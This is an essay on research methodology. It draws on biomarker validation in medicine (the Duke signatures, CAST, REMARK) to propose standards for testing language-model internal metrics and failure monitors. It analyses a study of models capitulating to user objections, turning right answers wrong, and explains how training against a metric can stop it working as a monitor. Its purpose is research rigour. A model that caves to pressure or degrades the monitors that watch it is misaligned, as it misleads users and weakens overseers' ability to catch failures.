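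A study of a language model can easily introduce differences in processing if researchers collect failures with one script and successes with another, using different prompt templates, software versions or numerical precision. Running both kinds of case in random order through the same code removes most of these differences. Researchers can also check the activations at the first token, which play a role similar to the noise region of the spectrum. Most language models read from left to right, so these activations can't depend on later text. If every prompt begins with the same token, they should be identical apart from rounding, and if a probe can predict failure from them, the failures and successes were processed differently.

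### The Duke gene signatures

In 2006, researchers at Duke University announced that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. For each drug, they chose cancer cell lines that were especially sensitive or resistant to it. They selected genes whose activity differed between the two groups, then used those genes to classify patients' tumors.

Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reconstructed the Duke team's analysis from the posted data. For doxorubicin, the team had reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients in its test set, but the study that supplied the samples had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. In the training data, a cell line named for its resistance to the drug was labeled sensitive. The training labels were reversed, so a model that worked would have recommended doxorubicin to the patients least likely to benefit.

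The test set also had only 84 distinct samples out of 122, and one of them appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times.

For another drug, cisplatin, the published signature included four genes that Baggerly and Coombes couldn't reproduce from the data, even after they corrected a one-row shift in the gene list. The Duke team had cited these four genes as evidence that the signature made biological sense. A plausible explanation is also weak evidence for an internal metric, because people can find one even for a feature selected by a programming error.

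The Institute of Medicine also found that the team had not locked its models before testing them. The team's validation studies used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumors, so they could not have tested one fixed rule. The cisplatin test was used in a lung cancer trial without any published validation on lung tumors. A test for a third drug, pemetrexed, had apparently been tried on only 17 lung cancer cell lines before doctors used it to choose treatments.

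Three trials enrolled 127 patients. Duke suspended them in October 2009, restarted them in February 2010, suspended them again that July and then ended them. It later contacted 162 investigators who had worked on 40 papers with one of the lead researchers. About two-thirds of the papers needed full or partial retraction, but none of the investigators had called for a retraction before Duke contacted them.

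Baggerly and Coombes remark that the most common errors are simple, and there are many ways to make simple errors when studying activations. Some software counts the input embeddings as layer 0, so two researchers who both take activations from "layer 20" may be using different layers. Benchmarks can contain duplicate questions. Reporting the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC hides reversed labels. Running the full analysis on a few responses whose correct labels are obvious would catch that mistake, as the misplaced cell line did.

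### First estimates that shrink

A biomarker study can overstate an effect even when its data are correct and its model is fixed. In 2011, Ioannidis and Panagiotou examined 35 associations between biomarkers and disease from highly cited papers. In 30 cases, the cited paper reported a stronger effect than the largest study of the same association. Only 15 of the 35 associations were statistically significant in the largest study.

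*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first studies of associations in 12 disorders with later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. It found 256 associations that were significant and had the same direction in both the first study and the meta-analysis. The first study overstated the effect by more than 50% in 150 of these (59%), and by more than 100% in 97. False positives can't explain this inflation, because these associations held up in the meta-analyses. The largest studies gave estimates much closer to those of the meta-analyses.

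The best-known study can overstate a correlation even if no research team searches for a strong result. Suppose 20 teams each test the same internal metric on 50 different questions, and its true correlation with failure is 0.20. The highest of the 20 correlations will typically be about 0.44. If the paper reporting it attracts the most attention, readers will expect a correlation more than twice as strong as the real one. A developer deciding whether to use a metric should therefore rely on the largest study or the combined results of all the studies, rather than the best-known one.

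### How many people does a brain study need?

Neuroscientists still debate how many participants they need to relate differences in people's brains to differences in their traits. In 2022, Marek and colleagues analyzed scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects. The median absolute correlation between a single brain measure and a trait such as cognitive ability was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest correlation that replicated was 0.16. The researchers concluded that such studies, known as brain-wide association studies, need thousands of participants.

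Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people, even with no correction for the number of brain measures. A typical brain-imaging study had about 25. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach 0.40 to be significant, which is more than six times 0.06.

One reply was that researchers should combine many brain measures in a single model. Spisak, Bingel and Wager argued in 2023 that such models can replicate with a few hundred people, and sometimes fewer. If 50 independent measures each correlate with a trait at 0.06, their best weighted sum correlates with it at √(50 × 0.06²) = 0.42, which about 40 people would be enough to detect. But this calculation assumes the researchers already know the weights. Estimating 50 small weights takes a much larger sample, so a small sample is enough mainly for testing a finished model. The same is true of a probe that combines thousands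 of activation values.

Rosenberg and Finn recommended scanning people during tasks that bring out the trait being studied, since relevant differences between people's brains may be larger during a demanding memory task than at rest. Others, including Gratton, Nelson and Gordon, emphasized scanning each person for longer to make the measurements more reliable.

In 2025, Ooi and colleagues compared the costs of two strategies: scanning each person for longer and scanning more people. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, adding scan time and adding people improved predictions by similar amounts. Beyond that, adding people helped more. But recruiting each new participant also costs money, so 30-minute scans were the most economical on average, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans.

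If a 10-minute scan has a reliability of 0.3, the formula for reliability gives 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56 for a 30-minute scan. The study then needs about 47% fewer people to detect the same underlying relation, but 60% more scanning time in total. For an internal metric, adding a question with a human-checked answer is like adding a participant, and sampling another response is like scanning for longer. Extra responses to each question may be worthwhile if people have to write and grade the questions. If a program can do both, more questions are usually better.

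These replies show that the required sample size depends on what researchers measure, how well they measure it and whether they test one measure or a combination. They don't contradict Marek and colleagues' result for single brain measures. Internal metrics often have much stronger correlations than 0.06, and a few thousand prompts are easy to obtain. Sample size is a greater concern in comparisons across models, where a few thousand independent cases don't exist.

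### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

After a heart attack, patients who have more than ten extra heartbeats an hour have a higher risk of sudden death. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to continue with it or take a placebo. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). A third drug, tested in a second phase, also increased deaths.

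The extra beats were a good predictor of death, and the drugs reduced them. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, which researchers could not have learned from the association between extra beats and death in untreated patients.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a test of a treatment. In practice, researchers check four conditions:

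1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

In CAST, the last condition didn't hold because the drugs affected survival in ways the count of extra beats didn't capture. The condition is also hard to confirm. A small study may find no further difference only because it lacks statistical power. Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value may also differ in other ways, since the treated patients needed a drug to reach it.

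Researchers therefore also compare trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. They need this comparison to judge how well the surrogate would predict the benefit of a new treatment, because an association across patients shows only whether people with better surrogate values have better outcomes.

The made-up example below makes the same comparison for five changes to a language model. Within each version of the model, responses with a higher metric value might still fail more often.

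| Change to the model | Fall in average metric (standard deviations) | Fall in failure rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | 0.2 | 4 |
| More varied training data | 0.4 | 5 |
| Weak steering | 0.6 | 3 |
| Strong steering | 0.8 | 0 |
| Training penalty on the metric | 1.0 | −2 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92 across the five changes, each of which provides only one data point. A developer who chose the change that lowered the metric most would pick the only one that increased failures.

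### Training or steering a model to improve a metric

When steering adds a vector to a layer's activations and the metric is the projection of those activations onto the same direction, the metric changes by exactly the amount added. This automatically meets Prentice's first condition, that the treatment changes the surrogate, so the change in the metric is no evidence that steering works. To find out whether it works, researchers have to measure failures, including kinds the metric was not meant to detect.

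Training on a metric can also break its relation to failure. Suppose half of a model's responses have a high metric value, and 50% of these fail, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 30%. Training then reduces the share of high-value responses from 50% to 10%. If the failure rates at high and low values stay the same, the overall rate falls to 14%. But if the model fails as often as before, with more of the failures at low metric values, the overall rate stays at 30%. In that case, if high-value responses still fail 50% of the time, the failure rate among low-value responses rises from 10% to 28%.

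In the second case, the developer also can no longer use the metric to catch most failures. Before training, a system that flagged high values would have caught 25 of every 30 failures. After training, it would catch 5 of every 30, even though the failure rate among high values is the same.

Chou and colleagues suggest several future uses for their geometric measures of image classifiers. One is choosing between finished networks, a prognostic use that their experiments tested directly. Another is "geometry-aware regularization", which would add a term for the geometry to the training objective. This would use the geometry as a surrogate, and their correlations don't show that it would work. Untrained networks also have high effective dimension, so training could preserve dimension by keeping variation that is useless for recognition.

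Some surrogates do succeed. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug will reduce strokes, and lower LDL cholesterol as evidence that certain drugs will prevent heart disease, based partly on randomized trials that measured strokes and heart disease directly. An internal metric could justify similar trust if many different changes to a model moved the metric and the failure rate together.

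### Limits of the medical analogy

The history of cholesterol supports Chou and colleagues' case for using predictive measurements before anyone understands the mechanism. Their other example, antidepressants that act on serotonin, fits less well. It shows that a treatment can help before scientists understand it, but doctors don't select or monitor patients by measuring serotonin, so it doesn't show the same for biomarkers. Still, their main point is reasonable for monitoring, where a developer needs reliable predictions more than an explanation.

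Researchers can also run identical copies of a model on the same prompts, with and without a change, whereas a patient can't take a drug and a placebo at the same time. Suppose the change prevents failures on 5% of 1,000 prompts and causes new ones on 2%, so the failure rate falls from 30% to 27%. If researchers had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 percentage points, too large to distinguish the improvement from chance. Using the same prompts for both reduces it to 0.8 points. Researchers can test dozens of changes this way in less time than a single clinical trial takes.

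Researchers who study internal metrics can easily build null comparisons, such as networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues, who compare interpretability to brain imaging, point out that this makes the field unusual among empirical sciences. Medicine has no equivalent, because no patient has the same anatomy but no biology. Researchers who study internal metrics therefore have less excuse than medical researchers for relying on a correlation alone.

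In other respects, biomarkers are easier to validate than model metrics. Medical researchers can study millions of people, whereas there are few models, and many of them are related. Human biology also changes very slowly, so a blood pressure trial from the 1990s is still informative. A new model release may have a different architecture, training method or set of common failures, and its developer may have trained it against the metric that others want to use as a monitor. Each release therefore needs its own check of the metric against graded failures, even if the metric worked on every earlier version.

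## A standard for studies of internal metrics

Medical researchers responded to unreliable biomarkers by writing standards for designing and reporting studies. Most of their rules apply to studies of internal metrics with little change.

### Standards from medicine

McShane, Altman and colleagues (2005), in *REporting recommendations for tumour MARKer prognostic studies (REMARK)*, wrote that years of research had produced a "pitifully small" number of clinically useful tumor markers. Later studies often contradicted promising early ones, and many articles left out details that readers needed to work out why. REMARK is a checklist of 20 items that authors should report. Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) explain each item in *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)*. The table lists the items that carry over best to studies of internal metrics.

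| Tumor marker study | Study of an internal metric |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses fixed in advance | Expected sign and size of the relation, and the unit of analysis |
| Whether the laboratory measured the marker without knowing outcomes | Whether the researchers computed the metric without seeing the grades |
| Every candidate variable considered | Every layer, token position, feature and metric tried |
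| How the researchers chose cutpoints | How they chose thresholds, including any inside the metric |
| Patients remaining at each stage, and why others dropped out | Questions and responses remaining after each exclusion |
| The marker's effect alongside standard variables, significant or not | The metric's effect alongside difficulty, length and confidence, significant or not |

REMARK covers reporting, while PRoBE (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation) is a study design. Researchers store samples from people like those who will take the test, before anyone knows who has the disease. Later they randomly select people with and without the disease from that group, and the laboratory measures the marker without knowing which is which. The researchers fix the marker's formula and the minimum acceptable performance in advance. For ovarian cancer screening, the minimum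 might be detecting 20% of invasive cancers a year before diagnosis, with false alarms in at most 2% of healthy women.

Stored model responses suit this design because one group can grade them while another computes the metric, and the groups can combine their files at the end. However, if failures and successes are matched by question, researchers can't use the matched data to estimate how many false alarms a metric would raise in use.

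*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. It requires that the evaluation data share no patients with the data used to train, tune or select the model. It also distinguishes discrimination, which AUROC measures, from calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If 10% of responses fail, and a probe gives every failure a risk of 0.9 and every success 0.8, its AUROC is 1, but its average predicted risk is 0.81 when the observed rate is 0.10.

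*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divided the development of a screening test into five phases. Biomarker researchers have widely accepted these phases, according to *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design*, a page from EDRN, the US research network that developed them.

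| Phase | Cancer marker | Possible equivalent for an internal metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumors with normal tissue to find leads | Search activations for differences between failures and successes |
| 2 | Test a simple assay on people with and without cancer | Test a fixed metric on new graded responses |
| 3 | Measure stored samples taken before diagnosis | Measure how long before a failure the metric rises |
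| 4 | Screen people and examine those who test positive | Run a monitor on live traffic and grade what it flags |
| 5 | Compare deaths with and without screening | Compare failures in traffic randomly assigned to be monitored or not |

Phase 4 studies don't show how many cancers a test missed, because doctors can't justify a biopsy for people who test negative. Developers, however, can estimate how many failures a monitor missed by grading a random sample of unflagged responses. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, 300 of the flagged responses are failures, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses contains 5 more. That implies about 495 missed failures among the 99,000 unflagged responses, so the monitor caught about 38% of all failures. With only 5 failures in the sample, the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 21% to 65%.

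### Did the checklists improve reporting?

The REMARK checklist seems to have improved reporting only slightly. In *Did the reporting of prognostic studies of tumour markers improve*, Sekula, Mallett and colleagues (2017) scored articles on 10 of the checklist's 20 items. The average was 53.4% for earlier articles, probably written without knowledge of the checklist, 57.7% for later articles that didn't cite it and 58.1% for later articles that did. In the four journals covered in both periods, later articles that didn't cite REMARK averaged 56.4%, compared with 56.5% for the earlier articles. Only 3 of the 53 articles that cited REMARK included a completed checklist, and none of those checklists covered all 20 items.

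Articles in journals that asked authors to follow REMARK scored 59.9%, compared with 51.9% in other journals, though other differences between the journals may explain the gap. Sekula and colleagues left out items that require expert judgment, so their study doesn't show whether reporting of those items improved. The omitted items include the list of candidate variables and the choice of cutpoints, which are among the most important for internal metrics. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found incomplete reporting of prediction models.

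A checklist alone is therefore unlikely to change much. A protocol should rely on steps that leave a record other people can check.

### The protocol

Suppose a research group wants to test whether a probe can pick out a model's wrong answers to chemistry questions.

1. **State the claim and the unit of analysis.** Here the claim is that wrong answers score higher than right answers to the same question, and the unit is the answer. The group also states the smallest useful result. If a monitor must catch at least 30% of failures, the whole confidence interval should be above 30%. Catching 45% of 200 failures would be enough (38% to 52%), but catching 40% of 50 would not (26% to 54%).
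2. **Fix the metric, grading rule and exclusions.** The metric includes the layer, token positions, prompt template, software and numerical precision. The grading rule must cover refusals and withdrawn answers.
3. **Plan several responses per question.** A pilot study shows how many questions will have both right and wrong answers.
4. **Name the baselines to beat.** These should include a question-only baseline, response length, the model's confidence and a text classifier. The group should tune them as carefully as the probe.
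5. **Choose null and positive controls.** The null should remove the relation in the claim and keep everything else, which here means shuffling grades among answers to the same question. For a positive control, the group can add an artificial signal of the expected size to the activations and check how often the analysis finds it.
6. **Split by question, and by model family if the claim covers other models.** All tuning stays on the training side.
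7. **Report estimates within and between questions.** Each needs an interval that treats questions, or model families, as the independent units.
8. **Test once on new data.** The group reports the result whatever it is.
9. **Intervene if the claim is causal.** The group changes the internal quantity and compares the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

For step 3, let m be the number of answers per question and P the total number of same-question pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The within-question AUROC of an unrelated metric has a standard deviation of about

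√[(m + 1) / (12P)]

To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.60, the group needs a standard deviation of about 0.10 / 2.8 = 0.036. If 20% of answers are wrong and two-thirds of the variance in outcomes lies between questions, this takes about 510 questions with 4 answers each, 150 with 10, or 68 with 20. Collecting more answers per question reduces the total from about 2,040 answers to 1,350, but a result from 68 questions depends more on which questions the group chose.

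Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, before seeing the outcomes. It offers less protection here than in a clinical trial because researchers can generate thousands of responses in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a plan. They can reduce this risk by writing the test questions after registration or by having another group withhold the questions until then.

Researchers can still use existing model responses. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* describes a grading scheme for cancer markers in which a large enough analysis of archived trial samples counts as level II evidence if researchers wrote the plan before running the tests. A second such study raises the evidence to level I, while an unplanned analysis counts as level IV or V.

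### The capitulation study as a worked case

Aamir and Bin Adil followed much of this protocol in their November 2026 study. They had previously found no usable capitulation direction in two small models, so they tested whether one appears in larger ones. Before collecting data, they recorded six hypotheses, the thresholds for success, the models and the order of the experiments.

The researchers asked eight models from two families the same trivia questions, then objected to each answer in four ways: by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or saying that other people disagreed. Each kind of objection had five wordings. Their earlier study had used only one wording of each and found that distress made Llama-1B capitulate much more than simple doubt did, but that difference disappeared when the wording varied.

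They found the direction using matched questions, on which a model switched to a wrong answer after some objections but kept the right answer after others. For each matched question, they subtracted the mean activations for kept answers from those for switched answers, then averaged the differences across questions. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the others. For Qwen-7B, 381 of the 568 questions passed an initial check that the model knew the answer. The judge confirmed 345 of those, and 75 were matched.

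A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded the average from 20 within-question shuffles by two standard deviations. The positive control was to separate prompts with an objection from prompts without one, using the same method. The AUROC was 1.000 in every model, so the method can find an obvious direction, although it might miss a faint one.

For three models, they also removed the direction from the activations at every layer and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer on held-out questions.

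| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Passed | Change in switching rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | No | |
| Qwen-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen-3B | 66 | 0.617 | No | |
| Qwen-7B | 75 | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen-14B | 61 | 0.720 | Yes | Planned but not run |
| Llama-1B | 84 | 0.569 | No | |
| Llama-3B | 84 | 0.655 | No | |
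| Llama-8B | 84 | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Seven of the eight directions exceeded their shuffled threshold, so researchers who required only statistical significance could have reported seven discoveries. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin above 0.70 predicts whether removing it changes behavior.

Three models are too few to show this. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes −4.8, so removal may have worked as well there as in Qwen-7B. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7. Detecting an effect of 2.1 points with 80% power would take about 720 questions, but the test used 97. As Altman and colleagues warn, a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another don't show that the groups differ. The estimates also don't follow the order of the AUROCs, since the only increase was in Llama-8B, which has the middle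 AUROC.

The fall in Qwen-7B, from 17.8% to 13.0%, is better evidence, but it should be compared with the effect of removing random directions from the same model. The study's negative control was the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B, which can't show how removing an arbitrary direction would affect Qwen-7B.

The direction may also partly reflect which objection the model received. The study had one response for each combination of question and kind of objection, so any two responses to the same question followed different kinds of objection. Qwen-7B gave in to simple doubt more often than to distress, so a detector of simple doubt would predict capitulation to some extent. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. These directions were all positively correlated, which suggests that the main direction captures more than the kind of objection. A baseline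 that uses only the kind and wording of the objection would test this.

The researchers pooled scores across questions, so most of the pairs behind the AUROC of 0.778 span different questions. The shuffles show that there is some signal within questions but not how strong it is. Each AUROC also comes from the model's best layer, which could easily explain why Llama-8B passed by 0.010.

Preregistration was most useful for a prediction that failed. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, in models of every size, objections would turn right answers wrong at a higher rate than they turned wrong answers right. This held in Qwen-0.5B, where objections turned 17.9% of right answers wrong and 3.6% of wrong answers right, but not in Qwen-14B, where the rates were 15.1% and 22.9%.

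They also documented five measurement hazards:

- **Numerical precision:** Running a model at either of two lower precisions changed 10% to 12% of the labels.
- **Withdrawn answers:** In Qwen-1.5B, the odds of giving in to distress were 0.41 times those of giving in to doubt when only switches counted. When withdrawn answers also counted, the ratio was 1.47.
- **Wording:** Some objections didn't ask the model to reconsider. Told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals.
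- **Software:** The program used for removing directions produced repetitive text in 13% of Llama-8B's responses, compared with under 1% in the program used for ordinary responses.
- **Thresholds:** Qwen-7B's best attention head had an AUROC of 0.840, which passed a threshold corrected for testing 784 heads (0.821) but failed its own uncorrected one (0.924). The uncorrected threshold assumed a normal distribution, and the shuffled results had heavier tails.

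The protocol calls for confidence intervals for the AUROCs and a comparison with predictors that take little compute, such as the model's confidence, and the study still lacks both. One author checked the judge's grades, but only on responses from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B. The three Llama models are also related, because Meta made the 1B and 3B versions from the 8B one.

### A probe that detects errors but doesn't predict failure

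Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, show why a claim has to name its outcome. They gave five models (two were the same model with and without extended reasoning) multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had replaced one earlier result with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. The AUROC barely changed when all versions of a problem stayed on the same side of the train-test split, and it stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error not seen in training.

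The same probe had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues had also preregistered the hypothesis that a score staying high over several steps would predict failure better than the highest single score. Neither measure predicted failure in any model.

The failure result is less certain than the detection result. The published figures imply 86 problems per condition, and a case counted as a failure only if the model solved the problem without the injected error. At most about 27 cases per model could qualify, which gives an interval that extends at least 0.13 on either side of 0.5. Most of the comparison cases were answers that would have been wrong anyway. The researchers also trained the probe to detect injected errors, so a probe trained to predict failures might do better.

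Acting on the probe's warnings had mixed results. One policy regenerated the previous step whenever the probe detected an error. In 65 test cases with Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected 21 final answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. A developer who knew only the detection AUROC would not have expected so many correct answers to become wrong.

### Minimum requirements for three uses

A search for promising features doesn't need the same evidence as a metric that helps decide whether to release a model.

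| | Exploratory work | Claim that a metric predicts failure | Metric used in a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Label the work exploratory and list everything tried | Dated plan with the claim, metric, grading rule and smallest useful result | The same, plus the threshold and the action it triggers |
| Data | Any graded responses, with their source | New questions, with several responses each for a claim about responses | Prompts sampled from the intended use, answered by the exact model up for release |
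| Grading | State the rule | People check a sample from every model | Independent people also check responses the metric didn't flag |
| Baselines | Difficulty and length | Question-only baseline, length, confidence and a text classifier | The same, plus existing safety tests |
| Controls | Shuffle outcomes and repeat the whole search | A null that fits the claim and a realistic positive control | Repeat both on the model up for release |
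| Split | By question | By question, and by family for claims about other models | The same, with test data the developer hasn't seen |
| Results | Best result and number of candidates | Estimates within and between groups, with clustered intervals | Failures caught, false alarms and calibration at the chosen threshold |
| Cause | Make no causal claim | Intervene if claiming a cause | Show that acting on the metric reduces failures |

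Before a release, developers should also measure failures directly wherever they can. An internal metric is most useful for failures that are rare, expensive to grade or less likely to appear in tests than in real use.

### Objections

Most of the extra analysis takes little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that several null comparisons take one pass through the model or less, and that resampling can reuse stored activations. In the chemistry example, 1,500 answers of 500 tokens each come to only 750,000 tokens. Human grading and interventions on large models cost more. Aamir and Bin Adil's plan required removing the direction from Qwen-14B, but they postponed this step because of a spending limit in the same plan. Researchers who can't afford a step can make a narrower claim.

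Strict rules could discourage researchers from exploring unexpected patterns, so Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework. The main aim of Pepe and colleagues' first phase is to find leads, but they still recommend cross-validation and a confirmatory study on new samples. Researchers can publish a lead without a confirmatory study if they label it as a lead.

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, but they can still run part of the test if the developer cooperates. The developer first gives them a hash of the metric's code, a short fingerprint that would change if the code did. The researchers then send new questions, the developer returns every response with its score, and the researchers grade the responses and analyze the results. The developer could still grade the responses privately, but if it then changed the metric, the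 code would no longer match the hash. The researchers would need further access to confirm that the scores came from the model's activations.

The most serious objection is that researchers may follow a standard only in form, since REMARK seems to have had little effect. Instead of a statement of compliance, journals and funders could ask for evidence, such as the dated plan, a list of departures from it and code that reproduces the results. Aamir and Bin Adil published all three. Even so, fixed thresholds can make small differences look important. Their judge's agreement with a human passed its threshold of 0.70 with a kappa of 0.707, and Llama-8B's direction passed with an AUROC of 0.710. With an interval around each number, readers could have seen how easily either could have failed.
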